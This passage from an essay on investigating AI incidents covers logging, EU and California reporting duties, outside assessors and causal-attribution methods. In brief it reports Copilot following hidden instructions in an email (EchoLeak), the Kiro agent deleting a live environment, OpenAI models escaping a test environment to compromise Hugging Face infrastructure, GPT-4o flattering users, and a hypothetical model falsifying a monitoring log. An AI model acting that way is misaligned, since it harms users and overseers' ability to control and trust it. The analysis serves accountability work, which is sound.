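| Material the system read | Whether anyone sent Copilot a malicious email before Microsoft fixed EchoLeak |
| Logs from filters and connecting code | What happened after software flagged Adam Raine's messages |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether Kiro had registered that the environment was live |
| Tool calls and permissions | Whether Kiro's engineer approved the deletion |
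| Access to the same model version | Whether xAI's tests of Grok's instructions give the same result again |

Some models write out their reasoning while working through a task. This text can reveal a false assumption or an unwanted plan, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always match the process that produced the answer. Investigators should therefore compare it with the actions in the log. If Kiro had written that the environment was only a test copy, investigators would still want to know what information it had received.

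To repeat a failure, investigators need the exact version of the model and the settings that control randomness in its answers. They may also need access to the model's internals or the surrounding code. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies provide secure or on-site access in serious cases. A company that keeps only the final conversation cannot show whether a filter missed a harmful reply or was switched off.

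Missing records can leave even a well-understood attack partly unexplained. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues note that public information isn't enough to tell which happened. The right fix depends on the answer, because better detection of malicious instructions would not help much if the model had already recognised them.

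Their framework covers management less well. Its list of factors includes nothing like Uber's decision to put one operator in each car, or the reported pressure on Amazon's engineers to use AI. Sidhu and colleagues address this gap by asking companies to keep records of design changes, safeguards, accepted risks and approvals. Without such records, an investigator might find the technical fault but never learn that somebody had warned about it.

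### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, starting on a date that depends on what they make. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful ones, must report such incidents to the authorities. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act a year later.

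Article 73 sets deadlines for reports about "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadlines are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2028 for the rest. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in another chapter, but it probably has little practical effect yet because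 the postponed sections define which systems are high-risk.

The omnibus also gives more work to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office will supervise systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms, and that it will receive reports of serious incidents. Grok on X appears to fit both descriptions.

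The Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. If EchoLeak really affected no customers, Microsoft would have had no serious incident to report, even though the flaw was worth investigating.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

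California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers a narrower set of "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these are theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control over a model, if it results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Developers must report an incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Grok's images and the Kiro outage would probably not qualify.

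The deception clause applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour". The exclusion is sensible because developers run such tests to find deception before release, and having to report every case they find might discourage them from testing.

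But applying the exclusion requires a judgement about cause. Suppose testers measure a model's hacking skill and tell it not to get caught, and the model then falsifies a log that its developer uses to monitor it. The developer could argue that the instruction elicited the deception, which would make the incident exempt. A critic could reply that the test was for hacking and that the model deceived its developer unprompted. Repeating the test without the instruction would help settle the dispute, but the developer must decide whether the incident is reportable and holds most of the evidence.

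New York's RAISE Act has the same problem because its final amended version adopts California's definition. An earlier version used thresholds such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.

A duty to report also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Ezell and colleagues point out that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asked for a "root cause analysis", but that the EU had not described how to conduct one. A company could comply by confidently naming one cause and leaving out the others.

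### Assessors inside and subpoenas from outside

In 2026 two developers began to give outside assessors much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received access like that of employees. Anthropic compares them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

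OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded assessors can learn how a system normally behaves before anything goes wrong, which an investigator arriving after an accident cannot. A company may be able to redact the exact text of a working attack and leave the explanation intact, but redacting the wording of a faulty system prompt could remove the explanation altogether. Delays can let a company's first account become the accepted one before anyone publishes a correction. The agreed scope may also leave out the decision that caused a failure.

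The US Federal Trade Commission can demand documents without a company's consent. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

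The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive business practices. Its inquiry may turn up evidence about why a model failed, but it could also end without establishing the cause, since a company can describe its safeguards honestly and still release a defective model.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. An open letter that Uuk summarises complains that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The NTSB could check company claims in Tempe because it had Volvo's data as well as Uber's.

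### The school in Minab

Outsiders may be unable to choose between explanations when the organisation that used an AI system withholds its findings. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven, a targeting system that uses AI, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

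Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may be true, but while the Pentagon withholds the evidence, the claim is as hard to check as the accusations against the software.

The reported causes could all have contributed. Old information may have marked the school as a military site, the software may have passed the error on, and people may have approved the target despite a warning. An investigator trying to separate these causes would need to know when somebody last checked the site, what Maven produced, who received any warning and how long the reviewers spent on the target. A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't show how carefully people checked them, because many reviewers may have worked at once and some targets may have been prepared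 earlier.

The developer of the underlying model may not know either. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). A rule that required only developers to keep and share records would therefore miss some of the most serious cases.

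### Reasons to keep records closed

Privacy is the best reason not to publish logs. People tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes and family quarrels, and removing names does not always hide who they are. But privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold logs from an investigator who must keep them confidential. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in incident reports and keeping fuller ones available on request. They add that the public should still get some information, such as partial findings or regular summaries of incidents, because otherwise nobody could hold the investigators to account.

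Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder, because deleting them protects users from leaks and prying officials but also destroys evidence. In 2025 Anthropic stored prompts and answers for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved customers arrange for no storage.

A 30-day limit is fine for a failure that somebody notices at once, as in Tempe, but not for one that surfaces months later. Companies cannot rely on automatic alarms to catch every failure in time. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage where harm is more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent handles money. That seems a fair compromise, though it requires companies to predict correctly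 where those risks are.

A company can fairly keep a weakness secret until it has fixed it, because disclosure could help the next attacker, and a government at war has good reason to hide how it chooses targets. Neither reason justifies withholding information that would not help an attacker or an enemy, such as whether anyone acted on a warning, or keeping records from every investigator, since some can work under secrecy rules.

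Companies also fear that honest records will end up in court. Ezell and colleagues say uncertainty about liability discourages organisations from documenting incidents, and the Raine family's use of OpenAI's post-mortem shows the fear is realistic. American law reduces this problem in transport by barring the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages from those accidents. Uber took part in the Tempe investigation and supplied much of the evidence that counted against it, although the legal protection may not have been its main reason.

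A similar rule for AI would make it less risky to be candid, but injured people could not use what may be the best analysis of their case. The rule would be easier to defend if it protected only the investigators' report and left the underlying records available to the courts. The Raines could still use ChatGPT's transcripts, even if they could not quote an official report explaining them.

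## Testing rival causes against each other

To explain a failure, an investigator has to work out what would have happened if something had been different, and even a complete set of records covers only what did happen. In the Tempe case, Volvo supplied part of the answer by simulating the crash with its own emergency braking switched on.

Chatbots and agents are easier to rerun than a car crash, because an engineer can give the same conversation to another model, or to the same model with other instructions. An investigator can test rival explanations in six steps:

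1. Decide exactly which harm to explain and what to compare it with.
2. List possible causes at every layer, from training data to management.
3. Write down what each suspected cause predicts.
4. Replay the failure with one factor changed, then with several changed together.
5. Report how the causes interact and how reliable each result is.
6. Discuss who is to blame.

Public arguments tend to begin with blame, and by the time anybody runs a test, each side has a position to defend.

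### The harm and the comparison

Whether a user counts as a cause can depend on how the investigator describes the harm. If a user who dictated a slur to Tay had stayed away, that post would not exist. But Tay would still have posted slurs that evening, because plenty of other people were using the same command. A company that describes the harm as the single post and a critic who describes it as the whole evening's slurs could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the user was a cause, and both would be right.

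Whether an action counts as a cause can also depend on which alternatives are considered. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, imagines two companies that pollute a river. Company A dumps 100 kilograms and company B dumps 60. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies are but-for causes. If it takes 80, A alone dumped enough, and B's waste made no difference. But if A might have dumped only 50, B's waste would have been decisive in that case, and two of the three definitions that Halpern compares count B as a cause because of that possibility.

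So the investigator has to say which alternatives were realistic. For the furniture shop, these might include the filter that its supplier offered and the previous version of the model, but not a chatbot that nobody could provoke. The investigator should ideally choose the alternatives before seeing any results, since almost any factor looks harmless next to a bad enough alternative.

### Predictions for the furniture shop

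Ezell and colleagues provide a checklist of more than 40 possible factors, from poisoned training data to an agent that loses track of its goal. An investigator would have to add management decisions to it.

Each suspected cause should then lead to a prediction that could turn out wrong. At the furniture shop, an investigator could rerun the forty chats in which customers received insults:

| Suspected cause | Change in the replay | Result if it was a but-for cause |
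|---|---|---|
| The customer's goading | Leave out his chat and the note it produced | No insults |
| The model's training | Use another model with the same instructions and note | Few or no insults |
| The missing filter | Switch the filter on | The model still writes insults, but customers don't receive them |
| Shared notes | Keep the note in the first customer's chat | No insults to other customers |

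All four predictions could come true, since a failure can have several but-for causes. If another model were just as rude, the note would look more important and this model's training less so.

### When one user in a hundred would have been enough

If the Financial Times's sources are right, three things combined to cause the Kiro outage:

outage = broad permissions AND a destructive choice AND no review

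"AND" means that the outage needed all three factors. Any one of narrower permissions, a smaller repair or an attentive reviewer would have prevented it. Each factor is therefore a but-for cause, and Amazon's phrase "user error, not AI error" presents a choice between causes that the formula does not require.

Tay's dictated posts had a different structure. Suppose a hundred users knew about the "repeat after me" command and each used it to post slurs:

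slurs = vulnerability AND (user 1 OR user 2 OR ... OR user 100)

By the but-for test, the vulnerability caused the dictated slurs, because there would have been none without it. But the test also implies that none of the hundred users caused them, because if any one user had stayed away, the other 99 would still have dictated slurs. That is absurd, because Tay would have had nothing to repeat if all hundred had stayed away.

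*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls this pattern "overdetermination" and describes a related one, "preemption", in which one sufficient cause stops another from taking effect. In a well-known example that Halpern uses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Hardly anyone would deny that Suzy broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her.

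The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair in *Causes and Explanations*. A factor can be a cause if it would have been decisive under suitably different circumstances. If the other 99 users had stayed away, the slurs would have depended entirely on user 1, so he counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does everyone else in the group.

The definition has further conditions that prevent Billy's throw from also counting as a cause. His rock never hit the bottle, and the investigator has to keep that fact fixed when imagining a world without Suzy's throw.

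*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account. Halpern's 2015 revision lets an investigator hold facts at their real values but not change them to imagined ones. Under that version, the hundred users together are a cause of the slurs, and each user is only "part of a cause". Halpern admits he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. For Tay, the versions agree that the users contributed and that the slurs depended on the vulnerability, which is what matters most in practice.

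Engineers can make the same mistake when they test one change at a time. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" before it blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. If each line alone had been enough to make Grok post hateful replies, deleting only one at a time would not have stopped them, and all three lines would have looked harmless. Testing every combination of the three lines, which takes eight versions of the instructions, avoids this mistake.

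OpenAI faced the reverse problem with the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, because changes that looked beneficial individually apparently did harm when combined. Testing every combination of three training changes could mean training eight models, which is much more expensive than editing a prompt eight times.

### Degree of responsibility

The repair makes every Tay user a cause, but it doesn't distinguish one user in a hundred from a vulnerability on which everything depended. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a score for this, which they call the degree of responsibility:

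degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the factor became decisive. If a candidate wins an election 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one person's vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the winner's voters scores 1.

For each Tay user, k is 99 because 99 others would have to stay away before that user became decisive, which gives a score of 1/100. The vulnerability was already decisive, so its k is 0 and its score is 1. In the Kiro formula, all three factors score 1. As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out, these scores, unlike probabilities, need not add up to 1.

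Engineers can use the score to find the single change that would have prevented the harm. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, which would have prevented some confusion, because the score is a poor measure of guilt. If ten thousand people had used Tay's command, each would score 1/10,000 for doing the same thing. Someone who typed a slur out of curiosity scores as much as someone who kept at it for hours. The vulnerability gets the highest score but can't be guilty, though the people who failed to find it may have been careless.

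A responsibility score of 1/100 also doesn't mean owing one per cent of the bill. If two rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and either alone would have broken it, each thrower scores 1/2. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American law may still let the owner recover the full $100 from one of them.

"Responsibility and Blame", by Chockler and Halpern, distinguishes blame from responsibility. It defines a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility he should have expected to bear, given what he knew. In its example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. The man with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each man thinks he has a one in ten chance of having the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

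A court may care more about what somebody should have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. His degree of blame is zero if he had no idea of the danger, but high if he should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. Likewise, if xAI believed its "low" rating for the risk of sexualised deepfakes, that reduces its blame only if the belief was reasonable. Degree of blame still leaves out most of what people mean by intention, so it can't distinguish a prank from a deliberate attempt to hurt someone.

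### Replaying 100,000 conversations

With chatbots, changing one factor usually makes a failure more or less likely, rather than causing or preventing it outright. An investigator can measure the effect by replaying many conversations and counting the failures.

OpenAI already does something similar before it releases a model. *Deployment Simulation* describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. The company estimates how often the new replies go wrong, then checks the estimate against real conversations after the release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tested the method on four models with roughly 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see any usage data. Investigators should take the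 same precaution, especially when they work for a company that has already announced a cause.

Suppose a company updates its chatbot and complaints about abusive replies rise sharply. The company blames hostile users, and its critics blame the update. To test these explanations, an investigator would replay the same conversations with both the old model and the new one. Of 100,000 conversations, 1% are hostile, meaning that the user tried to provoke abuse. The old model fails in 0.01% of ordinary conversations and 20% of hostile ones, while the new model fails in 1% of ordinary conversations and 60% of hostile ones.

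With the old model, that makes about 10 failures in ordinary conversations and 200 in hostile ones. With the new model, it makes 990 and 600. The investigator also runs both models on 100,000 conversations that are all ordinary:

| Model | Conversations | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1% hostile | 1,590 |
| Old | 1% hostile | About 210 |
| New | All ordinary | 1,000 |
| Old | All ordinary | 10 |

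The figures partly support both sides. Hostile users produced 38% of the new model's failures from only 1% of the conversations, which supports the company's account. But the other 990 failures happened to people who had done nothing to provoke them, and the old model would have failed about ten of those people.

Undoing the update prevents 1,380 of the 1,590 failures, or 87%. Keeping the new model but making all the traffic ordinary prevents 590, or 37%. The two shares add up to 124% because some failures needed both the update and a hostile user, so either remedy prevents them and they count towards both shares. Of the 600 failures in hostile conversations, the old model would have produced about 200 anyway, and about ten would have happened with the new model even if the users had been friendly. The remaining 390 needed both causes.

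One way to produce shares that add up is the Shapley value, which Chockler and Halpern mention. This method from game theory averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could have been added. Here it would split the 390 joint failures equally and assign 1,185 failures to the update and 395 to hostility, leaving ten that needed neither. Those shares might help two companies settle a bill. But an even split is a convention, and publishing only the shares would hide that undoing the update prevents 1,380 failures.

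The replay results can also be used to estimate the chance that an individual user would have avoided abuse under the old model. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbour catches a cold, there is a one in three chance that he would have avoided it without the insecticide. By the same reasoning, an ordinary user who received abuse from the new model would have had a 99% chance of avoiding it if the company had kept the old model. For a hostile user, the chance would have been two in three. Both figures assume that the update never prevented a failure. A careful investigator would check this by replaying the conversations in which only the old model had failed.

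### Where a replay is unreliable

A language model can give different replies to the same message, so one successful replay proves little. Rare failures are especially hard to count. The old model failed in ten of 99,000 ordinary conversations, but by chance it could easily have failed in five or fifteen. In a sample of 1,000, it would probably not have failed at all, and a tester might wrongly report that it never did. Running each conversation many times gives a steadier estimate, which the investigator should publish with a range.

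The company may also have deleted the old model, or changed the filters and tools that worked with it. An investigator can test the closest surviving version instead, but then any other difference between the two versions could explain the result. According to OpenAI, AI companies also usually can't share private conversations with outsiders.

OpenAI's method replaces only the next reply. In a long conversation, the user's later messages respond to what the original model wrote, so they may make no sense after a different answer. This would be a serious problem in Adam Raine's case, which involved months of conversations. A second model could play the user, but nobody would know how closely it resembled him.

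Some comparisons assume conditions that nobody could bring about, such as every user being friendly. The 37% therefore measures how much hostility contributed, not how many failures a company could prevent. If bans stopped half of the hostile conversations, they would prevent about 19% of the failures. The result also depends on who counts as hostile. If the investigator includes everyone who swore at the chatbot after it had insulted them, the investigator will count some of the update's victims as attackers.

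Organisational causes are the hardest to test. Nobody can put a more cautious manager in charge at OpenAI and rerun the week it released the update that made its model flatter users, or rerun Amazon's autumn without a target for using AI. Investigators have to rely on documents, interviews and comparisons with other teams. They should report such causes as untested, though the causes may still be important.

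### The case against a root cause

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, would object to much of this method. She explains that people in traditional investigations look for a chain of failures and call the first event the root cause. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) writes that "There is no such thing as a root cause". She thinks accidents happen because a whole system, including its managers and regulators, fails to keep a hazard under control.

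One of her examples is a nurse who did not give a patient a necessary drug before surgery. A traditional investigation would have stopped at the nurse's mistake. But the operation was new to the hospital, similar ones had not required the drug, and nobody had told her that this one did. The doctor was confused too, and everyone thought somebody else was responsible. The electronic record did not specify whose job it was, and the hospital had no procedure for checking. The same error had happened three times before investigators used a systems method and identified these causes.

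*Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare slides, applies Leveson's method to a 2006 Comair flight in Lexington, Kentucky, that took off from the wrong runway, which was too short for the plane. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft, and the pilots had chatted for 40 seconds when they should have been concentrating, so it would have been easy to blame them alone.

The analysis also records what each organisation did and why that seemed reasonable at the time. Construction work had made the route on the pilots' chart out of date. The airport had faxed a notice to the airline, but the airline left it out of the flight papers. A tired controller, working alone, cleared the plane for take-off while it waited at the wrong runway. His managers had received only verbal guidance to use two controllers, and their requests for more staff had been unsuccessful.

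A presentation published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, calls the search for a single culprit "root cause seduction", because finding one gives people an illusion of control. It adds that pilots appear in almost every chain of events leading to an accident, so investigators can always find something a pilot did and call it the root cause, and after a while everybody believes that pilots cause most accidents. The same could happen with AI, because almost every chatbot failure includes a message from a user, and a company can nearly always name that user as the cause.

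Leveson also warns that effects can feed back into their causes. The invented replay leaves this out because it holds the share of hostile conversations fixed at 1%. People who see a chatbot misbehave may try to provoke it themselves, as they did with Tay. Suppose only 0.5% of conversations would have been hostile if the company had kept the old model. The old model would then have produced about 110 failures instead of 210, and the update would account for 93% of the failures that followed it instead of 87%. An investigator can test for this feedback by checking whether hostility rose after the update.

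These are good reasons to look beyond the first cause that a replay confirms, but courts and engineers still need priorities. A judge can't order "the system" to pay damages and has to decide whether a particular company's conduct contributed enough to the harm. An engineer who can make only one repair today needs to know which will help most. A report that lists thirty contributing factors without ranking them may lead to no repair. Knight and Goldstein found that people blame organisations less when their structure is complicated, so such a report may also suit the company.

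Leveson's approach answers part of this objection. The MIT slides leave blame to the courts, but Leveson does rank repairs. She would first try to make a hazard impossible, then make it rarer, and only then limit the damage. In healthcare, that means giving food and medicine tubes different connectors, so that nobody can join the wrong ones, before relying on staff to be careful. For Kiro, the same order puts permission limits ahead of peer review.

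An investigator can reject the idea of a single root cause and still measure which changes prevent the most harm. In the invented case, the replay supports restoring the old model today. Investigators could then use a systems analysis to find out why the company released the new one, which the replay cannot show. Without that knowledge, the next update might be just as bad.

### A one-page record

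A short record makes it easier for others to check the conclusion and correct it later. The confidence labels here use the "known" and "potential" of Pittaras and McGregor, with "untested" added for causes that nobody could replay. The example is the furniture shop, with invented results from running each of the forty chats 50 times:

| Field | What to enter | Furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Who suffered what, and when | Forty customers received insults overnight |
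| Comparison | The realistic alternatives | The filter on, no shared notes, or another model |
| Versions | The exact model, instructions and settings | As saved in that night's logs |
| Baseline replay | Failures with nothing changed | Insults reached customers in 1,760 of 2,000 runs |
| One factor changed | Failures after each change | No shared note: 4. Another model: 240. Filter on: 30 |
| Interactions | Causes that did harm only together | The model was rarely rude without the note, and the other model was rarely rude with it |
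| Known causes | Causes that a test or record confirms | The note, the model's tendency to follow it, and the missing filter |
| Potential causes | Causes with some evidence | Instructions that had no rule on abuse |
| Untested causes | Causes that nobody could replay | Pressure for fast replies, and nobody on duty at night |
| Missing evidence | What could change the conclusion | The supplier's own tests of the model |
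| Repairs | The most effective available changes, in order | Delete the note and stop sharing notes, then switch on the filter |
| Blame | What each party intended, knew and should have known | The customer meant to provoke the chatbot but probably not to insult strangers. The shop knew about the filter. Nobody has established what the supplier knew |
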